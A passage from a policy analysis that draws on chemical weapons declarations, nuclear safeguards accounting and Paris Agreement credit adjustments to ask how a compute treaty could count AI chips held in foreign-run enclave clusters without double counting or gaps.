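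Limits on where Russia could put weapons within its own borders also did lasting damage. The original treaty restricted forces on Europe's northern and southern flanks, and Russia missed the 1995 deadline for meeting those limits. In 1996 the members agreed to let Russia keep 7,900 ground weapons instead of 4,360 in the original flank area from mid-1999. The adaptation kept a separate limit for part of that area, and Russia continued to demand its removal. A territorial ceiling for the whole country would not have caused this dispute.

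Russia's objection to NATO enlargement was partly about counting. National ceilings limit how many tanks each state may own, but not how many an alliance may have in total. By 2007, 22 NATO members belonged to the treaty, and their national ceilings under the adapted treaty added up to 22,424 tanks, compared with 6,350 for Russia. NATO's limit in 1990 had been 20,000. Even if every tank had been counted correctly, Russia would still have faced a larger alliance. Russia's proposed cap on NATO would have addressed this, but each new member would have had to fit within the existing total, so the other allies might have had to give up some tanks to admit it.

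## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declarations by both owner and host

Like the CFE Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires reports from both the state that owns a weapon and the state where it is located. Unlike that treaty, it sets no ceilings, because it bans chemical weapons completely. The Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and had 193 members at the end of 2024. Its members must declare any chemical weapons they have and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

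### The overlapping duties in Article III

Under Article III of the Convention, each state has 30 days after joining to declare:

- weapons that it "owns or possesses", wherever they are;
- weapons "in any place under its jurisdiction or control", whoever owns them;
- weapons on its territory that another state owns and possesses, if they are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control.

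Weapons in the first two groups go into a detailed inventory of locations and quantities. The third group goes into a separate report, and the text expressly excludes it from the host's inventory. Separate provisions cover weapons that one state abandoned in another.

| Weapons on the host's territory | What the foreign state declares | What the host declares |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned, at a site the host controls | Inventory | Inventory |
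| Foreign-owned, at a site the foreign state controls | Inventory | Separate report |
| Abandoned by the foreign state | What it left there | What is there |

The second row describes an enclave cluster almost exactly. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a host state could leave a foreign-run site off the register by arguing that the site was inside its borders but outside its jurisdiction. Under the Convention, a host that made this argument about chemical weapons would still have to list them in the separate report, because that report covers weapons in exactly that situation.

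The third duty also applies when the other state is not a member, because the text refers to "another State" rather than another party. In a compute treaty with the same wording, a member that hosted a non-member's cluster would have to report it. If a member owned a cluster in a non-member state, the member's own inventory would cover it.

As under MIRI's draft, a double declaration does less harm than a missing one. If two states declare the same shell, the OPCW has an extra entry to check, but if neither declares it, nobody inspects or destroys it.

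The wording would need one change to work for AI, from "another state" to "another state or its companies". It covers weapons that another state owns and possesses, whereas companies own most AI chips. If a treaty copied it unchanged, a government's own Private Hub in Saudi Arabia would go into the separate report, but a US cloud company's data centre under ordinary Saudi law would appear only in the Saudi inventory.

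A state must declare any chemical weapons factory it "has or has had" since 1946, even one that has been sold or closed. A similar clause would help when a company sells an enclave to a buyer from another country, because the seller's state would still have to declare it.

Article III also lets a state choose not to declare weapons buried on its territory before 1977, as long as they stay buried. The choice belongs to the state where the weapons are buried, so China could have left many of the weapons Japan buried there undeclared.

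### The weapons Japan abandoned in China

Japanese forces buried or abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. China's foreign ministry reports finds at more than 120 locations in 18 provinces, regions and municipalities. The Convention treats chemical weapons as abandoned if one state left them on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other's consent. An enclave cluster would differ legally because the host would have consented to it, but the case still shows what happens when two governments declare the same objects for years.

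China declares the weapons because they are on its territory, and Japan declares them because it left them there. Article I of the Convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them. The Convention's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed procedures, requires Japan to provide the money, experts and equipment, and China to cooperate. According to *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (Shen, 2026), China agreed, at Japan's request, to have the weapons destroyed on its soil. The work takes place in four large detonation chambers at Haerbaling, in the north-east, and at mobile plants in Harbin and Wuhan.

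In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) lists 153,677 abandoned chemical weapons items declared by China and 153,665 declared by Japan, a difference of less than 0.01 percent. Adding the two totals would give 307,342 items, about twice the real number. The OPCW reports them separately and gives a single figure, 118,620, for the items destroyed. It also counts abandoned weapons separately from the national stockpiles that eight states declared and have since destroyed.

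The two governments' totals probably match closely in large part because they cooperate on digging up and recovering the weapons, so they can record the same finds. The OPCW carried out 13 inspections of abandoned weapons in China in 2024 and met with both governments twice to discuss technical and practical issues. Both states' totals grow as the work proceeds, so they can agree on what they have found without agreeing on how much is still buried.

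The table shows Japan's declarations since then, from the Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands, Japan (2025) and Michii (2026), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MICHII Rokuichiro*.

| Date | Declared by Japan | Destroyed | Declared but not yet destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 153,665 | 118,620 | 35,045 |
| 31 August 2025 | 163,714 | about 133,659 | about 30,055 |
| 31 October 2025 | about 170,000 | nearly 140,000 | about 30,000 |
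| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 |

In those 14 months Japan destroyed 30,758 items, but its declared total rose by 29,468, so the number awaiting destruction hardly fell. At the same pace, Japan would destroy the remaining 33,755 by about June 2027 if nobody found any more. The two states' declarations agree closely on how many items they have found, but do not show how many are still undiscovered. A compute register would have the same limitation if many older chips had never appeared on any list.

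China and Japan disagree mainly about the pace of the work and the search for burial sites. Japan should have finished by 2007, and China says it has missed its deadlines four times. The current plan, submitted jointly by the two governments in 2022, expires in 2027. *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Japan cut its budget for the project by 22 percent this year. Japan says it has invested enormous human and financial resources.

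China also accuses Japan of withholding burial locations on the pretext that its wartime records were destroyed. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that researchers at a museum in Harbin had compared personnel forms from a Japanese chemical warfare unit with Japan's post-war investigations. They found that the unit had formed a team of about 70 people in August 1945 to dispose of its weapons, and have identified seven of them. The researchers hope that tracing the team's members will lead to burial sites. Matching declarations by the two governments would not help, because neither can declare a weapon it has not found.

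China and three other members have reported abandoned weapons on their territory, but only Japan has reported leaving weapons on another member's territory. The other three hosts' declarations therefore have no matching declaration from the state that left the weapons. The OPCW can still act on them, and in June 2024 it sent a mission to Germany to verify the quantity of weapons that Germany had declared as abandoned. If the rules had required only the abandoning state to declare, those weapons would not have been declared as abandoned.

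### Comparing importers' and exporters' reports

The Convention also uses paired declarations to monitor trade in toxic chemicals and their ingredients, which it lists in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses besides weapons, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry uses in large quantities. For each chemical in Schedules 2 and 3, states declare every year how much they imported from and exported to each country. The OPCW's secretariat then compares the importer's figure with the exporter's.

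A difference between the two states' declarations counts as a discrepancy if it exceeds the declaration threshold for the chemical. The thresholds are 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne for different groups of Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*, from the US think tank Stimson Center, explains that there is also a discrepancy if one state declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing.

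Declarations do not match for most of the larger transfers. The OPCW's report for 2024 covers trade in 2023, when 807 transfers were above the threshold. Of these, 567 (70 percent) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. For 2019, the figure was 581 of 817 (71 percent).

Declarations matched much more often for Schedule 1 chemicals. Both the sender and the receiver declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. These transfers are easier to track because there are far fewer of them, but states must also notify the OPCW of each one in advance instead of only declaring a total for the year. Under a compute treaty, declarations would probably match more often if both states reported each chip shipment rather than annual totals.

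OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes, most of which could affect AI chips too.

| Cause | What happens next | Possible equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A state confuses kilograms with tonnes | It corrects its declaration | One state converts chips to H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, the other by 16-bit speed |
| Goods leave in December and arrive in January | The OPCW deducts the quantity from the discrepancies for both years | Chips are in transit on the reporting date |
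| The exporter names a transit country as the destination | It corrects its declaration | Chips pass through a distributor in a third country |
| Goods enter a free port without the state's knowledge | The state adds them to its declaration | Chips enter a hub that local officials cannot inspect |

Two states' declarations can also differ when both apply the same threshold to each company instead of to the national total. In one of the OPCW's examples, this leads the exporting state to declare 1.2 tonnes of a chemical and the importing state to declare 2.6. States that exempted small chip buyers from reporting could end up with a similar mismatch.

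When the secretariat finds a discrepancy, it writes to the states, which check their records and return a form with the cause and any corrected figure. Suppose an exporter has declared 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the importer 20, a difference of 35 tonnes, which is above the 30-tonne threshold. The exporter then discovers that 20 of its tonnes were a different chemical and corrects its figure to 35. The remaining difference of 15 tonnes is below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained it.

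A compute treaty would need a smaller margin, because even 1,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents could soon complete a training run that MIRI's draft prohibits. Serial numbers would make that practical, since two governments can use them to check whether they have listed the same chip, which they cannot do for a litre of solvent.

Sometimes both states check their records and stand by their figures, so the discrepancy remains. Late reports add to the problem, because only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities in 2024 met the deadline. The members adopted guidelines on import and export declarations in 2008, but the share of mismatches in 2023 was almost the same as in 2019. A discrepancy is weak evidence that someone has diverted chemicals, because most have ordinary explanations. But with more than 500 discrepancies a year, a state that falsified a figure could hope to pass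 it off as a clerical error.

### Clarification under Article IX

Under Article IX, members "should, whenever possible", try to resolve doubts among themselves first. A member that suspects a violation can ask the other state for an explanation, and the other state has ten days to answer. The first state can also take the question to the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, which must pass it on within 24 hours. The other state then has ten days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the council can ask for more information and have experts examine the matter. After 60 days without a resolution, the first state can request a special session of all the members.

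A member can also request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory or under that member's control, without first asking for clarification. No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024.

States can ask each other for clarification without involving the OPCW, so it is hard to say how often they do. In a rare public case, 45 members used Article IX in October 2021 to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia answered within the deadline, but mostly with questions of its own. The procedure can force a state to reply but not to give a useful answer. One reason members seldom use the formal steps may be that the OPCW handles trade discrepancies by letter and the weapons in China through meetings with both governments. Another is that using the formal steps amounts to a public accusation.

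Clarification is harder when no second state has declared the same items. Syria owned its stockpile and kept it on its own territory, so the OPCW had no other government's declaration to compare with Syria's. From 2014 onward, the OPCW raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration. It had resolved only seven by the end of 2024, although Syria amended the declaration 20 times. A second declaration might not have exposed everything the former Syrian government hid, but it would have given inspectors something to check Syria's declaration against.

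### Applying the rules to the worked example

If the wording were extended to companies, the host state would list its own companies' 100,000 H100-equivalents in its inventory and the enclave's 100,000 in a separate report. The home state's inventory would list all 1,100,000 that it or its companies run, including those in the enclave. The two inventories add up to the correct total of 1,200,000. The separate report is only a check and does not count toward the total.

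The enclave would go unnoticed only if both states omitted it. If only the home state did, the host's report would show 100,000 chips with no matching entry, and if only the host did, the home state's inventory would still give the enclave's location. Nuclear safeguards reduce the need for such comparisons by transferring responsibility from one state to the next. An AI treaty could instead have the two states sign a joint declaration.

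However, if a foreign state owns chemical weapons at a site the host controls, both states must include them in their inventories under the Convention. Under the same rule, the chips in a US-run data centre subject to ordinary host-state law would count in both states' totals. To avoid this double counting, a compute treaty would have to move all foreign-run clusters to the host's separate report, whether or not local law applied at the site.

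The Convention also sets no ceilings, so it doesn't need a rule for whose allowance a weapon uses up. A treaty with ceilings would have to specify which list counts toward them. If the inventories counted, the result in the example would be the same as under the operator rule.

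## Nuclear safeguards: responsibility handed from one state to the next

Two members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may both have to declare the same weapon. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a state that exports uranium or plutonium hands responsibility for it to the importing state at a point the two have agreed. Safeguards are the reports and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

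*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for the IAEA's agreements with states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. These are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have voluntary agreements that cover only selected civilian facilities.

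### Which state's accounts the material enters

Under the model, a state accepts safeguards on all civilian nuclear work on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control in another country. If one state ran a reactor in another, the host's agreement would cover the fuel because it is on the host's territory, and the operating state's agreement would cover it because that state controls it. This makes it hard for a state to escape safeguards by moving its work abroad, but without a further rule, both states could report the same fuel.

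The IAEA's accounting rules imply that a foreign-run reactor would normally appear in the host state's accounts. The IAEA keeps one inventory for each state, covering all safeguarded material there, whatever its origin. Each inventory is divided into "material balance areas", usually single facilities, and every accounting report refers to one of them. The IAEA also negotiates a document on each facility with the state where it stands. However, the model agreement does not expressly excuse the operating state from reporting the reactor.

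Safeguards do not apply to uranium still in mining or ore processing, and a state can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities of other material, such as up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. A state may also withdraw material for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but it must keep the IAEA informed of the total amount withdrawn and any exports of it. A compute treaty that exempted military clusters could likewise require states to report the total number of exempt chips.

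### One shipment, from notice to arrival

Suppose state A sells state B 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel. The states must notify the IAEA in advance of any transfer above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

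The shipment comes to 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, so it needs advance notice. A shipment of 400 kilograms would come to only 0.64. But if A sent B two such shipments within three months, they would count together as 1.28, so A could not avoid giving notice by splitting the order.

A notifies the IAEA after signing the contract, normally at least two weeks before it prepares the uranium for shipping. The notice gives the expected quantity, the destination, the dates and the point at which B will take responsibility. B sends its own notice, which also names the handover point, no later than the day it takes responsibility. If A names the port of departure and B the port of arrival, the IAEA can ask them to settle the difference.

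Inspectors may measure and seal the uranium before it leaves A and check it again when B unpacks it. They must not delay the shipment or the unpacking.

A and B can choose the handover point, but responsibility must pass by the time the uranium reaches its destination. If they choose the moment of unloading at B's port, A must account for any uranium that disappears at sea, and B for any that disappears between the port and the plant.

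If the ship flies Panama's flag and calls at Singapore on the way, neither country becomes responsible for the cargo. Under the model, transit through a state's territory or carriage under its flag is not enough on its own to make that state responsible. Without that rule, four states could have had grounds to claim the cargo. The rule leaves only A and B, and B's responsibility begins when A's ends, so exactly one state is responsible at each moment.

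Continuous responsibility matters because material is most exposed during transport. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of such thefts over the past decade happened in transit, although the figures also include radioactive sources that could not be used in a nuclear bomb.

If B is a nuclear-weapon state and will not place the uranium under safeguards, A must arrange for B to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of accepting responsibility. The uranium then leaves A's accounts without entering a safeguarded inventory elsewhere.

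### When the shipper and receiver measure different amounts

If state A ships uranium it weighed at 1,000 kilograms, a plant in state B may measure only 998. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, the plant first records the receipt at the shipper's figure of 1,000. It then reports a "shipper/receiver difference" of 2 kilograms, dated to the day it established the new weight. The export and import entries therefore match, and the difference is recorded in a separate entry.

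The table shows the plant's accounts for the period, assuming that it started with 5,000 kilograms and sent 400 to customers.

| Entry | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 5,000 |
| Receipt from A, at A's figure | +1,000 |
| Shipments to customers | −400 |
| Book inventory | 5,600 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | −2 |
| Adjusted book inventory | 5,598 |
| Physical inventory at the end | 5,595 |
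| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

Because the plant recorded the difference separately, its accounts show that 2 kilograms relate to the shipment and 3 to the plant's own operations. Otherwise, the plant would appear to have lost all 5 kilograms. Neither figure proves theft, because measurements of material handled as powder, gas or liquid are never exact.

Small differences can add up. Someone who took 2 kilograms from each of 50 shipments would have 100 kilograms. The handbook therefore advises national authorities to set limits for individual differences and track them over time. The chemical weapons inspectorate, by contrast, stops treating a trade difference as a discrepancy once it falls below the threshold.

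Reactor fuel is simpler to account for because it comes in separate, numbered assemblies. Power reactor operators generally accept the shipper's figures and should have no material unaccounted for. AI chips can also be counted individually, so if state A reported sending 1,000 chips and state B reported receiving 998, measurement error could not explain the difference.

### Matching a million reports

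The IAEA compares shippers' and receivers' reports in a process called transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) gives a total of about 900,000 reported transactions a year, about 500,000 of them for transfers within or between states. The IAEA's software could match about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only 25 percent of the foreign ones. Staff had to compare the rest by hand.

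Nardi's *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares* gives figures for the 1980s on how many records remained unmatched after the manual check. One shipment can produce several records. The low figure for foreign transfers therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the shipments went missing.

| Year of shipment | Records of international shipments | Matched by computer | Matched by hand | Unmatched by May 1986 |
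|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 2,995 | 16,309 | 296 |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 2,824 | 17,116 | 176 |
| 1984 | 20,295 | 5,474 | 14,568 | 253 |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 5,416 | 13,390 | 1,864 |

For the first three years, about 1 percent of the records remained unmatched. The 1985 figure is higher mainly because many receivers had not yet reported. A state has 30 days after the end of the month in which its inventory changes to report the change, so the IAEA may not learn of a receipt on 1 March until the end of April. Nardi adds that the unmatched records up to September 1985 involved far less material than a nuclear explosive would need.

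The computer matched 27 percent of the 1984 records, and three decades later Gilligan and colleagues reported that it matched about the same share of foreign transfers, 25 percent. They do not say how many transfers were still open after the manual check, but they describe cases that could stay open for years or even decades. They suggest that the IAEA publish the number of unmatched transfers by country to put pressure on governments.

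Most matching failures have mundane causes. The software requires both reports to use the same name for a batch of material, but the receiver may not know the shipper's name for it or may prefer its own. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) explains that the receiver may also divide one batch into several or combine several into one. In Nardi's example, the shipper enters the wrong country code and the receiver uses a different batch name. Even a manual search may then fail until someone notices the errors.

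One suggested remedy, from Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, is to link batch names to container identification numbers. Frazar and colleagues built a prototype of a shared digital ledger that would try to match each transfer as soon as a state entered it. This would reveal mismatches sooner, but states would still have to enter the right country and batch. For chips, using serial numbers would avoid most of the trouble with names.

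*Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014) notes that nuclear-weapon states report transfers voluntarily, whereas states with comprehensive agreements must report them. A nuclear-weapon state may therefore report a shipment that the other state does not, or leave out details the software needs. Gilligan and colleagues recommended that nuclear-weapon states agree among themselves which transfers to report.

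### Uranium with a foreign owner

Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German shareholders, enriches uranium at Almelo in the Netherlands for power companies in other countries. Suppose that 50 tonnes of the uranium there belong to a Japanese power company. That uranium is counted in the accounts for the Netherlands because it is located there, even though Japan could claim it through its owner, and Britain or Germany could claim it through Urenco's shareholders. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, reports it to the IAEA as the regional authority for European Union members.

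If the Japanese company had bought the uranium in Canada and shipped it straight to Almelo, the uranium would never have entered Japan's accounts. Japan would also have nothing to report if the company sold it to a South Korean buyer while it was in storage. The events that change an inventory under the IAEA's model agreement include imports, exports, nuclear reactions and theft, but not a change of owner.

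Legal ownership would be a particularly poor basis for accounts in the European Union. According to an IAEA glossary, the Euratom Treaty makes enriched uranium and plutonium the property of the Community. If the IAEA counted by legal owner, fuel stores in the Netherlands and Spain would be in the same account. Counting by material balance area puts them in separate accounts.

Countries that supply nuclear material still want to know what happens to it. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s, under agreements that forbid military use. National authorities may require "country of obligation" reports for material under such agreements, so they can tell each partner about the material subject to its conditions.

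The uranium at Almelo could therefore appear in both the Dutch inventory and a separate report to Canada. This would not be double counting, because the IAEA's inventory does not include the report to Canada.

### From a query to the Board of Governors

For shipments it cannot match, the IAEA sends the exporting state a statement of unconfirmed shipments every six months and sends importing states a quarterly list of shipments that others say they have sent them. Most cases should end with a corrected report. The IAEA can also ask for clarification, and its inspectors can compare a facility's records with the state's reports and investigate the causes of a shipper/receiver difference.

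If the state's explanations and the routine inspections are inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may include additional locations. It must consult the state first and needs the state's agreement for the extra access. If the state refuses, the matter can go to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can call for urgent action even while a formal dispute is under way.

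The Board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been diverted. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. The Board does not have to prove diversion, so a state that keeps poor records cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that nobody has found the missing material.

In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea did not match the country's declaration of how much plutonium it had produced. The IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board of Governors reported the case to the UN Security Council that April. The IAEA knew from the discrepancy where to press for answers, but it had no way to force North Korea to admit inspectors.

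Other disputes about an agreement can go to arbitration. The state and the IAEA each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either side delays for more than 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. The tribunal's decision binds both sides, but a state cannot use arbitration to challenge the Board's finding that verification has failed.

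This procedure covers disputes between a state and the IAEA, not between an exporter and an importer. If exporter A insisted it had delivered the uranium and importer B denied it, the IAEA would have to investigate each state under that state's own agreement. Two states that disagreed about an enclave cluster would need a tribunal that could hear both in one case.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

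Nuclear accounting follows the material because nobody can make a weapon from it without physically having it. The operator of a French reactor can sell electricity to Italy without changing either country's nuclear accounts, which is harmless because electricity can't be made into a bomb. With AI chips, the concern is the computing power itself, which customers can rent from abroad.

Safeguards accounting would therefore not record the sale or rental of an enclave cluster. The host state's chip count would remain correct but would not show who now decided what the chips computed. Extending the handover rule to chips would require the states to report a change of control even when no hardware moved.

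The exporter's control after delivery also differs. A state that sells reactor fuel usually has little to do with running the reactor, so it makes sense for its responsibility to end on delivery. But a home state whose company ships chips to its own enclave may have as much practical control after delivery as before. If responsibility passed entirely to the host, the government best able to direct the operator would not be responsible for the cluster.

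Safeguards also put the strictest duties on states without nuclear weapons and rely on voluntary reports from the five states with recognised arsenals. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so a compute treaty that treated its leading states as leniently would leave most of the chips out of its mandatory accounting.

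## Greenhouse gas accounts: fuel nobody counts and credits two states claim

Greenhouse gas inventories, like nuclear accounts, go by location. Each state reports the emissions from the power stations, farms and traffic on its territory, whoever owns them. Ships and aircraft on international journeys fit this rule badly, because much of their carbon dioxide enters the air outside any state's territory. No state includes these emissions in its total, and governments have never closed this gap. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets one state pay for an emission cut in another and count the cut toward its own target, so both states might claim it. Governments have agreed on a bookkeeping rule to prevent this.

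### Fuel outside every national total

When a ship bound for Brazil takes on fuel in Rotterdam, the Netherlands estimates the emissions and reports them separately from its national total. Anyone calculating a world total can add these emissions back, unlike the compute of an enclave cluster that both states disclaim. But the United Nations climate convention secretariat's *Information on greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and maritime transport* (UNFCCC, 2005) found such data in only 55 of about 100 developing countries' reports.

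Negotiators originally expected to divide these emissions among states. UNFCCC (1996) listed eight options for doing so, each with drawbacks. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* identifies the five that negotiators kept for further work.

| Who would count the emissions | Main drawback | Kept in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
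| No state | Nobody is clearly responsible for reducing them | Yes |
| All states, in proportion to their national emissions | Landlocked states would have to count shipping emissions | No |
| The state where the fuel is sold | Ships can refuel elsewhere to avoid a tax | Yes |
| The state of the transport company, the registry or the operator | These can be three different states | Yes |
| The state of departure or arrival, or both | Journeys with many short stops are hard to divide | Yes |
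| The state where passengers or cargo start or end their journey | No system existed to collect the data | Yes |
| The passenger's home state or the cargo owner's state | Cargo can change owners at sea | No |
| The state in whose space the emissions occur | The high seas belong to no state | No |

The choice would have shifted large amounts between countries. The table below gives the UNFCCC's figures for the early and mid-1990s, with fleets measured by carrying capacity. A dash means the country was not listed among the leading ones.

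| Country | Share of world fleet registered there | Share of world fleet owned there | Share of ships' fuel oil sold there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 15.0% | – | – |
| Greece | 7.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| United States | 2.3% | 8.7% | 21.0% |
| Netherlands | – | – | 12.3% |

A rule assigning emissions to the state where a ship is registered would have made Panama count the emissions of about a seventh of the world fleet, though registry states often had little to do with running the ships. A rule assigning emissions to the state where the fuel was sold would have raised the Dutch emissions total for 2002 by almost 27 percent and Slovakia's by less than 0.1 percent.

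These differences probably explain much of the failure to agree, but poor data also played a part. UNFCCC (1999) reported that many states had trouble separating international from domestic fuel sales. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 made agreement less urgent. It kept emissions from international fuel out of national totals and required industrialised states to limit them through the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN bodies for shipping and aviation.

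The climate negotiators' technical committee has kept the subject on its agenda ever since. UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA* records many sessions at which the committee noted reports from the two bodies, failed to agree on conclusions or postponed the discussion. In November 2025, 30 years after first taking up the subject, the committee postponed discussion until June 2026.

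### What the shipping and aviation bodies have done

The UNFCCC estimates that international shipping and aviation each produced about 2 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The shipping industry now produces nearly 3 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). That figure appears to include domestic shipping, which national totals already cover, so the share missing from national totals is somewhat smaller. International flights probably produce between 1 and 2 percent of carbon dioxide emissions.

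The IMO has tried to regulate ships directly, which avoids the question of which state they belong to. Its draft Net-Zero Framework of April 2025 would have required "remedial units" to be bought for any ship whose fuel produced too much greenhouse gas per unit of energy. The price would have been the same for a Greek-owned ship and a Japanese-owned one, so nobody would have needed to add up emissions by country.

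Member states still had to adopt the framework, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked it in October 2025, and it failed again in early December 2026. *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that talks will continue on a weaker outline, which would let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a fund. The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

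The delay has left room for regional rules. The European Union charges for half the emissions of a voyage between one of its ports and a port elsewhere, which resembles the 1996 option of dividing a journey's emissions between the states of departure and arrival. If the state at the other end charged for the whole voyage, the shipowner would pay for 150 percent of the emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a global rule to replace regional charges and prevent this double charging.

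ICAO's offsetting scheme, CORSIA, requires airlines to buy carbon credits for emissions above 85 percent of the 2019 level on routes between participating states. But it does not assign the emissions to states, and airlines owe nothing for emissions below the threshold.

Military fuel has its own rule, which governments adopted in a decision at Kyoto in 1997. States report emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter separately and leave them out of national totals. Emissions from other operations go into the totals of "one or more" of the states involved. If US forces buy fuel in Germany for a joint exercise, at least one state must count it, but the rule does not specify which. The data are also poor because states find it hard to separate military aviation fuel from civil, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency notes.

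### A reduction sold to another state

Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement lets states trade emission cuts. A traded cut is officially called an "internationally transferred mitigation outcome", but most people call it a credit. Each credit normally stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another gas.

Suppose a state that would emit 10 million tonnes a year replaces diesel buses with electric ones, which cuts its emissions by 200,000 tonnes, and sells the whole cut to a state that emits 5 million. If the buyer subtracts the 200,000 tonnes and the seller doesn't add them back to its own total, both states count the same cut, because the seller's inventory is already lower.

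The remedy is a "corresponding adjustment". The seller adds to its emissions what the buyer subtracts.

| Tonnes | Seller | Buyer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in the inventory | 9,800,000 | 5,000,000 | 14,800,000 |
| Corresponding adjustment | +200,000 | −200,000 | 0 |
| Adjusted balance | 10,000,000 | 4,800,000 | 14,800,000 |
| Target | 9,900,000 | 4,800,000 | 14,700,000 |

The buyer meets its target, but the seller misses its own by 100,000 tonnes because it sold a cut that it partly needed. Without the seller's adjustment, both states would appear to meet their targets, and their combined balances would be 200,000 tonnes lower than their actual emissions.

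The UNFCCC's *Article 6.2 Reference Manual* (2025) stresses that the adjustments do not change national inventories. The adjustments go into a separate balance that states use to track progress toward their targets, so anyone can still see from the inventories what each territory emitted.

If an airline buys the credits for CORSIA, the seller still adds 200,000 tonnes but no state subtracts them, because the airline uses the credits against its own obligation and its emissions were never in a national total.

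When a state has a target for a single year, the timing of its credit trades can change its result. In an example in the manual, a state sells credits for 3,833,000 tonnes between 2023 and 2030 and uses 2,800,000 tonnes of bought credits. In 2030 alone, it uses 120,000 tonnes more than it sells. If it adjusts year by year, it subtracts 120,000 tonnes from its 2030 emissions. If it uses its average net sales over the eight years, it adds about 129,000 tonnes. The rules allow both methods, although the first also requires the state to set out a path of emissions for the earlier years. A state that chose the first method could improve its 2030 result by selling early and buying late.

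### From authorisation to expert review

An emissions cut becomes a tradable credit only when the seller's government authorises its use abroad. Authorisation also commits that government to make the adjustment, as the Government of Canada (2023) noted in a submission to the negotiations. So a project developer cannot use up part of the country's climate target without the government's approval.

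The adjustment is due at the "first transfer". For credits that count toward another state's target, this is the first time they move abroad. For other uses, such as CORSIA, the seller may choose authorisation, issuance or final use as the trigger, according to *Article 6 Position Briefs ahead of COP29* (2024) from IETA, an emissions-trading industry association. A seller that chooses final use never has to adjust for unused credits, which is reasonable, but the adjustment for used ones may come years after the sale.

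Each state must be able to track its credits, usually in a registry that gives each credit a unique identifier. The state files an initial report no later than authorisation, a list of transactions by 15 April each year, and a fuller account, including the adjustments, every two years.

The secretariat then compares the lists. In the manual's example, state A reports transferring 5,000 tonnes to state B, but B reports acquiring and using 6,500 tonnes, 6,000 from A and 500 from state C. The check approves the 5,000 tonnes that appear on both lists. It flags another 1,000 because A never reported transferring them, and the remaining 500 because B has not filed an initial report for that programme.

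The check compares credits one by one, so errors cannot cancel out, but it does not show whether State A forgot to report a transfer or State B invented one. If State A has not filed its list, the result is "not available" rather than "inconsistent", so a late report from one state delays the check on the other.

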